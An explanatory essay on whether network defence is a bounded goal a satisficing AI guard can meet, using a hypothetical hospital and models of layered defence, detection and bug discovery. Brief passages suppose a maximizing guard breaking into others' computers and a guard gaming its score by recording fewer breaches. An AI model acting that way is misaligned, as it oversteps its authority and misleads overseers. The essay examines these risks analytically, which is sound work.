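# Is defence a bounded goal that a satisficing AI can fully achieve?

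## What would make defence a bounded goal

A goal is bounded if there is a level of success beyond which its owner wants nothing more. Selling a house for an acceptable price is a bounded goal, unlike getting as rich as possible. Defence means protecting something, such as a computer network or a whole society, against attackers who want to harm it, and it is not obvious whether that goal is bounded. This matters in AI safety because a system that pursues its goal as far as possible can do great damage on the way, so some researchers hope to build systems that do a job well enough and then stop. If some level of defence is enough, such a system could provide it and lose little by stopping there. If attackers can always search further for weaknesses, the system may have to search without limit too, and stopping would give attackers another weakness to exploit.

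### Satisficing and maximizing

The idea of stopping at "good enough" goes back to the social scientist Herbert Simon. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) criticized the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows his options and can put a value on every outcome. If option *a* leads to outcome *s* with probability P(*s* | *a*), and that outcome has value V(*s*), economic man picks the option with the largest sum of V(*s*) × P(*s* | *a*) over all outcomes. An agent that chooses this way is a maximizer. Simon saw no evidence that people facing choices of any complexity make such calculations, or could.

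Simon replaces the full scale of values with two ratings, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. For example, a man selling his house decides that $15,000 is acceptable. He has to answer each offer before he sees the next, and he takes the first that reaches his price. This can save an enormous amount of effort. Simon tried a similar method on two middle-game chess positions, where the next sixteen moves allow roughly 10²⁴ variations. By looking for a good move instead of the best one, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play.

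In 1956 Simon coined "satisficing" by combining "satisfy" and "suffice" (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015, *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*). In the sense relevant to AI, a satisficer accepts any option whose expected score reaches a set level.

Simon's rule does not guarantee that a satisfactory option exists. He wrote that when a search finds none, the standard can drop, as when a seller with no takers lowers his price, or the search can widen to options the seller had not considered. Simon thought that more persistent organisms rely more on widening the search. A guard whose employer has fixed the standard can only widen the search, and how far it has to search depends partly on the attackers.

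### An AI guard for a hospital

Suppose a hospital puts an AI system in charge of protecting its network. The system can install software fixes, watch traffic, disconnect machines and change who may log in. The hospital instructs it to keep the yearly chance of a breach at or below 1 in 1,000, where a breach means that an intruder reads patient records or halts equipment that patients depend on.

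Suppose the hospital had instead told a maximizing guard to make a breach as unlikely as possible. That guard would have reason to cut the network off from the outside world, lock out every doctor with a weak password and break into the computers of anyone it suspected, because each step might reduce the risk slightly. *The Defender's Dilemma*, a report by Libicki, Ablon and Webb (2015) for the American research organization RAND, counts isolating sensitive parts of a network as a loss, since a network is worth less when less of it connects. A guard scored only on breaches would ignore that loss.

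*Mild optimization*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, uses a stock example from AI safety research. Someone asks a powerful AI to paint one car pink, hoping it will stop there instead of filling galaxies with pink cars. Mild optimization means pursuing a goal without searching for extreme ways to score higher on it. It is appealing partly because extreme options are often harmful in themselves, and partly because a hard search is more likely to exploit any flaw in the design. For example, if the hospital's score counted only the breaches that the guard records, a guard searching hard enough could discover that the easiest way to improve the score is to record fewer breaches.

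Attackers are under no such restraint. A criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service can keep searching for as long as it finds worthwhile, using methods that the hospital would never allow its own guard to use. But Libicki and colleagues assume that hackers weigh effort against gain, so a well-defended system may put many of them off. In the researchers' judgement, an organization that faces a determined state intelligence service needs a system that is close to impenetrable. The same figure of 1 in 1,000 can therefore be easy for one hospital to reach and very hard for another, depending on who is attacking.

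### Three questions inside the word "bounded"

Someone who calls defence bounded could mean any of three things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The hospital's target has a limit because the order sets one. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a breach is enough, and the guard gets no extra credit for reducing it to 1 in 10,000. An order to make breaches "as rare as possible" would have no limit short of zero.

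**Does the effort needed to reach the target stay limited as attackers grow stronger?** The decree doesn't settle this. Suppose attackers make *n* independent attempts a year and each succeeds with probability *p*. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *n* × *p* when that product is small. To keep this chance at about one in a thousand against 1,000 attempts a year, the guard must hold *p* to about one in a million. If attackers make a million attempts, the same target requires a *p* of about one in a billion, which is a thousand times lower.

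How much this costs the hospital depends on how expensive it is to lower *p*. If a redesign makes a whole class of attacks impossible, further attempts of that class cost the hospital nothing. If every halving of *p* costs the same amount, a thousandfold rise in attempts adds about ten times that amount. That growth has no limit, but a hospital could probably afford it. If each halving costs twice as much as the one before, the total rises roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, and an attacker who can make attempts cheaply can make defence unaffordable for the hospital. This is only a sketch, because attackers learn from failure and real attempts are therefore not independent. Still, much of the argument about defence depends on which of these three cases is closest to reality.

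Spending figures don't show whether defence is a bounded goal. Libicki and colleagues cite an estimate from the research firm Gartner that worldwide spending on cybersecurity was close to $70 billion a year and growing by 10 to 15 percent annually. But the number of machines to protect was also growing, so the rise could as easily reflect more machines as a more expensive standard of safety.

**Does the agent stop once it reaches the goal?** A maximizer may never stop, even if its score has a ceiling. Suppose an AI scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Painting a car is easy, but a maximizer compares expected scores, and a 0.9999 chance of a pink car beats a 0.999 chance. It would always have a reason to add another coat of paint, or to paint a spare car in case something happens to the first. A hospital guard that maximizes its chance of a year without a breach would behave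 the same way. After reducing the risk of a breach to 1 in 1,000, it would keep working towards 1 in 10,000. A satisficer may stop at its threshold, but its rule doesn't require it to. Designs for mild optimization try to close this gap.

So a target with a ceiling may still take unlimited resources to reach, and an agent may keep going even when the resources it needs are limited. An agent can also have a stopping point without a ceiling on its target. Libicki and colleagues hold that an organization should minimize the sum of what it spends on security and what it expects to lose to attacks. Under that rule fewer losses are always better, but spending ends where the next dollar would save less than a dollar. That point depends on prices. If protection is expensive, a guard following the rule correctly might stop while the hospital's yearly risk is still 1 in 100, ten times what the hospital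 was willing to accept.

### Goals to achieve and goals to maintain

Selling a house or painting a car is a goal that an agent achieves once, but keeping intruders out is a goal it has to maintain, since a network that was safe in March can be breached in April. This changes what two of the questions mean. For a maintained goal, the relevant measure is resources used per year, because even trivial upkeep adds up to an infinite total over an infinite future. Stopping means doing only the upkeep that the target requires, rather than ending the defence altogether.

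A goal can need constant maintenance and still be bounded. A thermostat, for example, can hold a room at 20 degrees for decades at modest cost. But hackers, unlike the weather, study the defences they face. Libicki and colleagues describe how companies bought tools that recognized the signatures of known attacks, attackers disguised their code, and defenders switched to watching for suspicious behaviour. The networks and software being defended also change. The same researchers argue that defenders would eventually gain the upper hand if these stood still, but the industry depends on innovation.

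If the world doesn't change, an agent that tolerates a small error can finish its search. Reverdy and colleagues studied satisficing in the "multi-armed bandit" problem from decision theory, in which an agent faces a row of slot machines with fixed but unknown average payouts and learns about each only by playing it. An agent that insists on identifying the best machine with certainty has to keep returning to the inferior ones, and the number of returns grows with the logarithm of the time it plays. An agent content to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a machine whose average is within ε of the best can stop exploring after a finite number of plays, on the order of log(1/δ)/ε².

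This result may not help the hospital, even though its target tolerates some error, because it relies on the assumption that each machine's payouts follow a fixed distribution. An adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and changes method until something works, breaks that assumption. What the guard learned last year may no longer apply to the attacks it faces.

The period the instruction covers also matters. The hospital's order caps the risk in each year, so a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 satisfies it, even though that adds up to about 3 percent over 30 years and roughly even odds over 700. If the hospital had asked for a 1 in 1,000 chance of a breach *ever* happening, the yearly risks would have to shrink fast enough for their sum to stay within that figure, for example 1 in 2,000 in the first year, 1 in 4,000 in the second, 1 in 8,000 in the third, and so on. The guard would then need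 to improve every year, indefinitely, even if attackers never got any better.

### The defender's dilemma

The usual argument that defence is unbounded is the defender's dilemma, which holds that a defender must block every attack while an attacker needs to succeed only once. On 12 October 1984, a Provisional IRA bomb exploded in the Grand Hotel in Brighton, killing five people but missing Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, who was staying there. The IRA's statement to the government later that day, quoted in *The Iron Lady and the IRA* (McIntyre, 2024), is the most famous expression of the dilemma: "we only have to be lucky once. You will have to be lucky always."

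The statement was a threat, and people who make threats have good reason to exaggerate. Its background is at least as informative. After the bombing of the London department store Harrods in December 1983, the country quickly went back to business, which McIntyre takes as a sign that the government would put up with an "acceptable level" of IRA violence. Such a level works like a satisficer's threshold. On McIntyre's account, this tolerance, together with tighter security, led the IRA to look for a much larger propaganda victory. If that is right, the attackers responded to the threshold by seeking an attack that the government would not tolerate. One episode proves little, but a thermostat does not face an opponent who adapts to its setting.

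The phrase was in print in computer security by December 2002, when Microsoft Press published *Writing Secure Code*, a manual for programmers by Michael Howard and David LeBlanc. The contents list at the bookseller O'Reilly includes a section on "The Attacker's Advantage and the Defender's Dilemma", with four principles. The defender must cover all points, while the attacker can choose the weakest. The defender can prepare only for known attacks, while the attacker can probe for unknown vulnerabilities. The defender must always be vigilant, while the attacker can strike at will. The defender must play by the rules, while the attacker can play dirty.

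By 2009 the security specialist Richard Bejtlich, in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, could assume that all his readers knew the defender's dilemma. He paired it with an intruder's dilemma, in which the intruder must avoid leaving a single sign that a defender notices. RAND used the phrase "defender's dilemma" in the title of its 2015 report. Most of the 18 security chiefs whom Libicki and colleagues interviewed for it thought that attackers had the advantage and would keep it, though the researchers warned that the sample was too small and haphazard for statistics. More recently, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* restated the dilemma for the age of AI as one in which an attacker needs one working path to one objective, while a defender has to block every path to every objective.

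Taken literally, "lucky always" means a target of zero successful attacks. That target makes sense for protecting a prime minister's life, where a single failure is final. The hospital has set a less strict target, which helps but doesn't remove the dilemma, because the risk still grows with the number of attempts.

The four principles also differ in how much difficulty they create for a bounded goal. Covering all points is a large job, but any given network has a finite number of them. Any goal that must be maintained requires constant vigilance, which can take few resources. Unknown vulnerabilities are more serious, since the guard cannot count what nobody has found. However, IEEE's *Writing Secure Code*, a critical review of the book, treated that principle as an example of what goes wrong when designers lack a stated basis for their design. The principle about rules bears most directly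 on a restrained AI. Attackers will keep breaking into the hospital's computers even if the hospital forbids its guard to break into other people's.

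## The case that defence can be finished

Unknown vulnerabilities may be few enough for a defender to find them all. Bobby Holley of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argued in April 2026 that this is now possible. If he is right, an AI guard can finish the search for flaws and stop, leaving attackers nothing to find. Even if some flaws remain, several layers of protection, long encryption keys and the risk of detection could hold attackers off with only a slow increase in resources.

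### Running out of flaws

Holley wrote Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* to accompany a Firefox release that fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an AI model. He wrote that browser makers had until then quietly considered it unrealistic to eliminate exploits (working methods of using a vulnerability). They tried instead to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with almost unlimited budgets could buy them, and so valuable that even those attackers would hesitate to use one on an ordinary target.

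He attributes the attackers' advantage to the work it takes to find flaws. Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks, reaches some parts of the code better than others. Experts find many of the remaining flaws by reading the source code, but they are scarce. An attacker can devote months of expert work to finding one flaw, but a defender can't do that for every part of a browser. Once a machine can find flaws in source code as well as the best experts, finding them all takes far less work. The attacker's months of work are then much less useful, because the defender's machine has probably found the same flaw.

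Holley concluded that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all. Every program has a finite number of defects, but that alone doesn't show that defenders can find them all. A 128-bit encryption key also has a finite number of possible values, and nobody can try them all. The argument therefore depends on the second claim. As evidence for it, Holley says that Mozilla found no category or complexity of flaw that people could detect and the model could not, and that the model found no flaw that an elite researcher could not have found. Holley doubts that future models will uncover strange new kinds of flaw, because people build software like Firefox in modules so that they can reason about it.

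Both observations compare the model with human experts, so they don't rule out flaws that neither the model nor the experts can find. Holley himself warns that AI-written code could exceed human understanding. If it does, flaws might become harder to find as fast as the tools improve.

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed that the technology favours defenders if they can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. Browsers come close to meeting this condition because they receive frequent updates. Elsewhere, fixes can take years or even decades. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) attributes such delays in critical infrastructure to systems that cannot stop running, systems that need old software to work with other equipment, and developers that have gone out of business. The hospital may well have all of these problems.

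Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, think that companies such as Google might soon use teams of AI agents to check all the software they rely on before vulnerable code goes into use. But most organizations are far from this. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Holley's argument is therefore much stronger for a browser maker than for a hospital that runs hundreds of products made by other companies.

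### When extra effort helps the defender

The idea that finitely many flaws favour the defender has a precise form. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. Suppose a system has *F* flaws. The attacker makes enough effort to find *A* of them and the defender enough to find *D*, each at random. The attacker gains a zero-day whenever it finds a flaw that the defender has missed. The expected number of zero-days is

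E[zero-days] = min(*F*, *A*) × (*F* − min(*F*, *D*)) / *F*

The number of zero-days the attacker can expect is the number of flaws it finds multiplied by the share the defender has missed. Take a system with ten flaws. If each side finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days. If each finds five, the figure rises to 2.5. If each finds eight, it falls to 1.6, and if each finds all ten, it is zero. Extra effort on both sides helps the attacker until each has found half the flaws, and helps the defender after that.

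When attackers and defenders put in little effort, they rarely find the same flaw. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued from this that looking for flaws does little to protect anyone. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, his conclusion holds while the defender has found only a small share of the flaws. If it has found 1 in 100, then 99 percent of what the attacker finds still works. But the overlap between their finds must grow as the defender gets closer to finding every flaw.

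Most of the defender's benefit comes from finding the last few flaws. To expect one zero-day in the ten-flaw system, an attacker has to find two flaws if the defender has found five, and all ten if the defender has found nine. This is awkward for a satisficing defender, because stopping after finding 90 percent of the flaws makes the attacker's work much harder but leaves one that a determined attacker can still find.

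Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same pattern wherever four conditions hold:

- Full coverage of a point stops attacks there.
- The defender can afford full coverage of every point.
- At lower levels of spending, there are gaps that an attacker can exploit.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere.

Defending a border of limited length is one example of a task that can be finished. Once there are enough troops to hold all of it, an attacker can no longer gain by massing forces at a weak spot.

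Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of hitting. On average, one missile in 100 gets through. If the attack grows from 100 missiles to 10,000 and the defence grows in proportion, the average number that get through rises from one to 100. The defender could prevent this only by firing enough interceptors to block every path to the ship, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is practical, partly because the interceptors would get in each other's way. Software is a better candidate for a finished defence because once a flaw is fixed everywhere, nobody can exploit it.

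The model assumes that no new flaws appear during the contest. Murphy and Stone point out that real systems usually keep changing. New features, suppliers' changes and new employees all create openings, and even a fix can introduce another flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe's long-run claim allows for this, since it says that defence has a decisive advantage if defenders can find large majorities of their flaws faster than new ones arrive. Defence would then be a goal to maintain, but the work involved would depend mainly on how much new code the defender adds and would not increase with attackers' effort.

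The model also assumes that each side finds flaws independently of the other. If both use similar AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender. Holley's argument depends on this overlap. But an attacker with a much better AI model would find flaws that the defender's tools miss.

### Layers against many attackers

A defender who has not found every flaw can still force an attacker to combine several. Firefox, for example, confines each website to a "sandbox", a separate process with few privileges. To take over the computer, an attacker typically needs one flaw in the code that displays pages and another in the sandbox. This approach is called defence in depth. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) models how well it works as the number of attacks grows. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging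 Technology, first published the model in April 2025.

In Lohn's notation, *n* is the number of layers, *p* is the chance that any one layer fails to stop an attempt, and *N* is the number of attempts. An attempt beats every layer with probability *p*ⁿ. The chance that at least one of the *N* attempts succeeds is therefore

*L* = 1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴺ

Lohn's example uses poor layers of defence, each of which fails 43 percent of the time. Ten of them together let through about 1 attempt in 4,600, so the chance of a breach in five independent attempts is about 0.001, the hospital's target. Meeting that target takes about 27 layers against 5 million attempts and about 43 against 5 trillion. Each millionfold rise in attempts therefore requires only 16 or 17 more layers.

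If each layer requires about the same resources, this is close to the middle case described earlier, where each halving of the attacker's chance of success requires the same additional resources, so an attacker cannot win by numbers alone.

Some of Lohn's assumptions favour the attacker. He assumes AI attackers inventive enough to make every attempt different, whereas today's worms (programs that spread by copying themselves) repeat the same attack everywhere, so a network that stops one copy usually stops them all. He also assumes that every layer of defence is equally strong, which is the weakest arrangement for a given average failure rate. For example, a layer that always fails and a layer that never fails have an average failure rate of 50 percent, but together they stop every attack.

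But layers have drawbacks that the formula leaves out. Lohn notes that each may slow people down, annoy them or add expense, and a doctor who must pass 27 checks to open a patient's record may find a way around them. Stronger layers would help because fewer would be needed. If each failed only 10 percent of the time, about ten would hold against 5 million attempts.

The attackers' skill matters more than their numbers. If better methods raised the failure rate of each layer from 43 to 66 percent, the hospital would need about 54 layers against 5 million attempts instead of 27. At 90 percent it would need more than 200. Lohn acknowledges that AI might invent better tactics than people do, but his calculations of how many layers a defender needs hold *p* fixed while the number of attacks grows. They therefore give much more reassurance about a large number of attackers than about a highly skilled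 one.

### Encryption

Encryption is the clearest case of defence that takes much less computation than attack. A cipher scrambles data with a secret key, and a brute-force attacker tries one key after another. A key of *k* bits has 2ᵏ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. According to Ars Technica's *Contrary to popular superstition, AES 128 is just fine* (2026), the 128-bit version of the widely used cipher AES has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and a brute-force attack would take about 9 billion years.

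A longer key adds very little work for the defender. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, 10 with a 128-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key, so moving to the longer key adds roughly 40 percent to the work of encrypting. It also multiplies the number of keys an attacker must try by 3.4 × 10³⁸. Ten extra bits are enough to offset a thousandfold increase in the speed of an attacker's computers. A defender can therefore choose a key length that leaves a comfortable margin against brute force and not have to increase it later.

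This holds only if attackers have nothing better than brute force, which Jaques (2024) calls a "structureless" attack because it ignores how the cipher works. Mathematical shortcuts can take far less computation, and AI has already weakened at least one proposed standard for digital signatures. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer JP Aumasson (2026) thinks established symmetric ciphers, in which both parties share a key, are much safer. These ciphers repeatedly mix simple operations that disrupt each other's patterns, leaving little structure for an attacker to reason about. By July 2026, the best new attack Anthropic's Claude had found on 128-bit AES covered only 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds.

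Nobody has proved that breaking such ciphers must take exponential time, though, and assumptions of this kind can fail. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding values that make a certain kind of logical formula true. The hypothesis was that for some constant *c* above zero, every method needs time at least 2ᶜⁿ for a formula with *n* variables. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new method does not speed up every problem in the same broad family, and in its *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the method will never beat the solvers people already use in practice. The refutation gives attackers no practical way to break AES, but it is a reason to treat exponential attack times as a well-tested assumption rather than a proven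 fact.

A good cipher also protects only part of a system. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the flaws Claude had earlier found in major encryption libraries came from programmers' mistakes in implementing the algorithms. The hospital can encrypt its patient records with a key no attacker can guess and still lose them to someone who steals a doctor's password.

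### Attackers who learn and intruders who must hide

Lohn's first formula assumes that an attacker learns nothing from a failed attack. An attacker who adapts does much better. In the extreme case, each layer stops the attacker's first attempt against it, but the attacker can always beat it after that. Breaking through *n* layers then takes only 2*n* attempts, so 27 layers would fall after 54.

Defenders can regain the advantage by watching for intruders. In Bejtlich's intruder's dilemma, a single sign is enough to give the intruder away. Bejtlich argued that an intrusion becomes easier to notice as it spreads, because each new machine can hold more signs of it. Bianco (2021) made a similar case in the talk *Five Lies and a Truth*, arguing that the defender's dilemma covers only the moment of entry. An exploit provides a foothold, but the intruder still has to carry out the rest of the attack,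 and each step gives the defender a chance to notice. Defenders can also set traps with decoys.

Small chances add up over the steps of an intrusion, as they do over repeated attacks, but here they favour the defender. If each step has a 5 percent chance of detection, an intruder who needs 20 steps stays hidden 36 percent of the time, and one who needs 100 steps stays hidden less than 1 percent of the time.

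Lohn combines layers, learning and detection in one model. An attacker keeps trying a layer until it breaks, and it then stays broken for that attacker. Each attempt carries a chance *d* of detection. When the defender detects an attacker, it removes the attacker and repairs every layer. If *p* and *d* are small, the defence is viable when

*nd*/*p* − ln(*N*ₐ) > 1

where *N*ₐ is the number of attackers and ln is the natural logarithm. An attacker needs roughly *n*/*p* attempts to break everything, so *nd*/*p* is about how many detections those attempts would normally produce. The chance of avoiding them all is about e^(−*nd*/*p*). Multiplying by *N*ₐ gives the expected number of attackers who get through, and the condition keeps that number low.

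With 100,000 attackers, ln(*N*ₐ) is about 11.5. Lohn assumes each attempt has a 5 percent chance of breaking a layer and a 5 percent chance of detection. Fifteen layers then give 15 − 11.5 = 3.5, and the chance of at least one breach is just under 5 percent. Doubling any one of the number of layers, the attempts needed per layer or the detection rate cuts that chance to about 1 in 100 million.

The threshold of 1 is lenient, since a defence that only just meets it still has roughly a 30 percent chance of a breach. Lohn recommends exceeding it by more than a few. To cut the chance of a breach to 1 in 1,000, the hospital would need a value of about 7, which takes 19 layers with the same figures.

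That is encouraging if the hospital can detect 5 percent of attempts. If intruders found ways to cut the detection rate to 0.5 percent, the hospital would need about 190 layers, and if it couldn't detect them at all, no number of layers would be enough. Bejtlich warned that security teams often cannot see what is happening on machines that belong to other departments. Lohn notes that attackers often work slowly to avoid setting off alerts.

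Detection also has to come before the breach. The hospital counts a breach as soon as an intruder reads patient records, so catching the intruder a minute later does not help meet its target. In Lohn's model, an attacker needs time τ to beat each layer of defence and the defender detects intruders at rate λ, so an intruder gets past a layer unseen with probability e^(−λτ). If λτ is 1, about 20 layers hold against a million attacks. If attackers double their speed and detection does not improve, the defender needs about 40. If both sides double their speed, each attack is as likely to succeed as before, but attackers can make more attacks in the same time.

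Defenders have some control over this race. They can require human approval for risky actions, limit how fast data leaves the network, or lock an account after failed logins. A restrained AI guard could do all of this without touching anyone else's computers, though each measure slows the hospital's own staff.

Lohn's model of learning attackers leaves out information sharing because he expects attackers to keep quiet for fear that defenders are listening. Rival gangs might, but an organization running 100,000 AI agents could easily pool what its agents learn. If the hospital removed each agent it caught without repairing the layers that agent had broken, the 15 layers in Lohn's example would fall after about 300 attempts in total. His model therefore depends heavily on the assumption that every detection leads to a full repair. However, it also leaves out the benefit to the defender when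 a repair made against one attacker stops others, as a password reset often would.

### One flaw behind every layer

The most serious objection to defence in depth is that a single flaw may defeat several layers at once. Raising *p* to the power *n* is correct only if the layers fail independently. If one administrator's account controls a hospital's firewall, antivirus software and alarm system, an attacker who steals that account can switch off all three.

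Let *c* be the chance that, at some point in the year, attackers use a flaw that defeats every layer. Lohn's first formula then becomes

*L* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × [1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴺ]

More layers shrink the second part towards zero but leave the first part unchanged, so *L* can never fall below *c*. If *c* is 1 percent, the 27 layers that seemed to be enough against 5 million attempts leave a total risk of about 1.06 percent. Another hundred layers would reduce it only to 1 percent, still ten times the hospital's target.

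More attackers could also raise *c*. If each of the 5 million attempts had an independent one-in-a-million chance of finding the shared flaw, at least one would almost certainly find it. The cost would then no longer grow slowly, which is what made layers attractive.

An AI guard with powers over the whole network could add to this problem. It may strengthen every layer, but anyone who gains control of it could get past them all. The hospital would lower *p* by using such a guard, but it might also raise *c*.

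Defenders can reduce *c* by making layers differ from one another. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that a panel of cryptographers recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that one break cannot undo everything. About 70 percent of the browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare already uses a newer encryption standard, which browsers typically pair with an older method. If each method had a 1 percent chance of failing and the failures were independent, both would fail only 1 time in 10,000.

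In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, the cryptographer Eli Ben-Sasson (2026) also wants systems that can switch algorithms without a complete rebuild. Such systems would shorten the time attackers have to exploit a broken algorithm, but would not prevent the break itself.

Variety helps only when an attacker has to defeat every method. If a hospital offers five different systems for logging in from home and any of them gives full access, an attacker needs to defeat only one. Products that look different can also depend on the same operating system or code library.

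Someone who thinks defence can be finished can therefore answer the objection by combining layers with Holley's exhaustive search. The hospital does not need to find every flaw in its software if independent layers can limit the damage from most of them. It needs to search most thoroughly in the parts that every layer depends on, such as the login system and the guard's own controls. These parts are much smaller than the hospital's software as a whole, so a search for all their flaws is more likely to finish.

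## The case that attackers leave no stopping point

A defender can find every flaw in the most important parts of a system only if those parts have few enough flaws. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, argued in 2001 that large products have far too many, so even a part-time attacker will usually find one that a well-funded defender has missed. Later writers added that attackers need only one open path, that fixes arrive late, and that some flaws are impossible to recognize from the code alone. If attackers also keep increasing their effort, a defender with a fixed target has to do the same, perhaps without limit.

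### A million bugs

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson imagines that a product like Windows 2000 has 1,000,000 bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy works for the IRA and wants to steal a list of informers from a British Army computer. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, whose job is to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which together give him 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

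A million bugs that each turn up once in a billion hours produce one find every 1,000 hours between them, so Paddy can expect to find one bug a year. The chance that Brian finds any particular bug in a year is

1 − e^(−10,000,000 / 1,000,000,000) = 1 − e^(−0.01) ≈ 0.00995

Brian can therefore expect to find about 9,950 bugs. Paddy's bug could be any of the million, so the chance that Brian has already found it is about 1 percent.

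Anderson wrote that Brian finds 100,000 bugs and has a 10 percent chance of finding Paddy's, but both figures are about ten times what his premises imply. Correcting them strengthens his point, because Brian puts in 10,000 times as many hours as Paddy and still misses Paddy's bug 99 times in 100. Anderson also wrote that Brian would find the bug after ten years, by which time Paddy would have found nine more. On the corrected figures, Brian would still have less than a 10 percent chance of having found the first one by then.

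The bugs Brian finds may also improve security less than the arithmetic implies. Anderson joked that Microsoft would soon be filtering out Brian's endless bug reports. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw also has a reason not to report it, because reporting it would protect the agency's own citizens but stop the agency from using the flaw against foreigners. Anderson concluded that even a modestly funded attacker can break anything large and complex, though he allowed that there are some ways to avoid this, such as making the critical part small enough to search completely.

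However, Brian's job in this example is finite. To cut Paddy's chance of finding a usable bug in a year to 1 in 1,000, Brian would need to find 99.9 percent of the bugs. That takes about 6.9 billion hours of testing, or 690 years at his current rate. AI systems that did 690 times as much testing could finish in a year. If Paddy then recruited enough helpers to put in 1,000 times as many hours, Brian would need only twice as much testing, 13.8 billion hours, to meet the same target.

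### When the remaining bugs are harder to find

That slow growth depends on every bug being equally hard to find. Real bugs vary, and Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* explains why this is bad for the defender. Testers find the easy bugs first, so after *t* hours they have removed most of the bugs that tend to show up within *t* hours, but many rarer ones remain. Under certain assumptions, the failure rate falls only as *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on how good the code was to begin with. Halving the failure rate then takes as much new testing as the product has already had.

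Suppose *K* is 1 and the defender will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 hours of attack turn up a flaw. Meeting that target takes a million hours of testing. Keeping the same chance against a million hours of attack takes a billion hours of testing. The defender's work now grows in direct proportion to the attacker's, as in the earlier case where each halving of the risk takes twice as much work as the one before.

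Anderson's law assumes that testers find bugs at random, and it holds only while they have tried a tiny share of the program's possible inputs. Once they have tried every input, no bugs remain, but testers will never manage that for most programs, since one that reads just 16 bytes has 2^128 possible inputs. However, a tester that understands the code doesn't have to sample inputs at random. Holley's hopes for Firefox rest on AI models that can understand code, and if he is right, the law may greatly overstate how much work an AI defender needs to do.

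### One open path

Even a defender who has secured one route into a network has to worry about the others. The Cloud Security Alliance describes this structure as an "OR of ANDs". To use a given path, an attacker must get past its first layer of defence *and* its second *and* its third. To breach the system, the attacker can use one path *or* another. If there are *m* independent paths, each with *n* layers that fail with probability *b*, the chance of a breach is

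*P* = 1 − (1 − *b*ⁿ)ᵐ

If an attack path has three layers of defence that each fail 10 percent of the time, an attacker gets through 0.1 percent of the time. With 100 such paths, the chance of a breach is about 9.5 percent.

This is Lohn's first formula with paths in place of attempts, and the same remedy works. Five layers on each path instead of three would bring the total risk back to 0.1 percent. But the defender would have to add the two extra layers to all 100 paths, unless one layer, such as a login check, could cover many paths.

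Paths are rarely equally well defended, and attackers can pick the weakest. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker wants a company's production data. A direct attack has to get past a patched flaw, a divided network and encryption, and its chances of success against them are 0.01 percent, 1 percent and 0.01 percent. The whole attack therefore succeeds 1 time in 10 billion (the paper prints 1 in a billion). The attacker could instead trick a developer into opening a malicious email and steal the login details saved on the developer's computer. The email filter fails 1 percent of the time, the computer's protection fails 5 percent of the time, and the stolen details work 90 percent of the time, so this path succeeds about 1 time in 2,200. Strengthening the defences against the direct attack would make almost no difference to the company's risk.

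Other people's software also exposes the defender to attack. A typical business application may use hundreds of outside packages, and an attacker who compromises one popular package can gain access to thousands of organizations.

The paper calls the attacker's search bounded and the defender's problem "not just unbounded" but growing faster than the defender's capacity to limit it. The paper's numbers are illustrative rather than measured, and its formula supports a weaker claim. Any given network has a finite number of paths, and the number grows mainly because the organization adds systems and connections. A hospital that stopped expanding its network would slow that growth, however hard attackers worked. The paper also acknowledges that the attacker's advantage is "current, not eternal". It predicts that the odds will shift toward defenders as they close off paths and software makers use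 AI to remove flaws before release, though old systems will benefit less.

### Fixes that arrive late

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that AI often favours attackers, especially in biology and critical infrastructure. Developing a treatment for an engineered pathogen would probably take longer than creating the pathogen, which would spread in the meantime. Flaws in infrastructure take a long time to repair, and AI could let even novices search for them automatically.

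Ordinary organizations are slow too. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests that attackers typically start exploiting a newly disclosed critical flaw within a week, while a data centre takes about 60 days to fix it. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports a warning from Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, cautions that an AI defender that wipes a computer or shuts down a service by mistake can do serious damage, and that an attacker might trick it into doing so.

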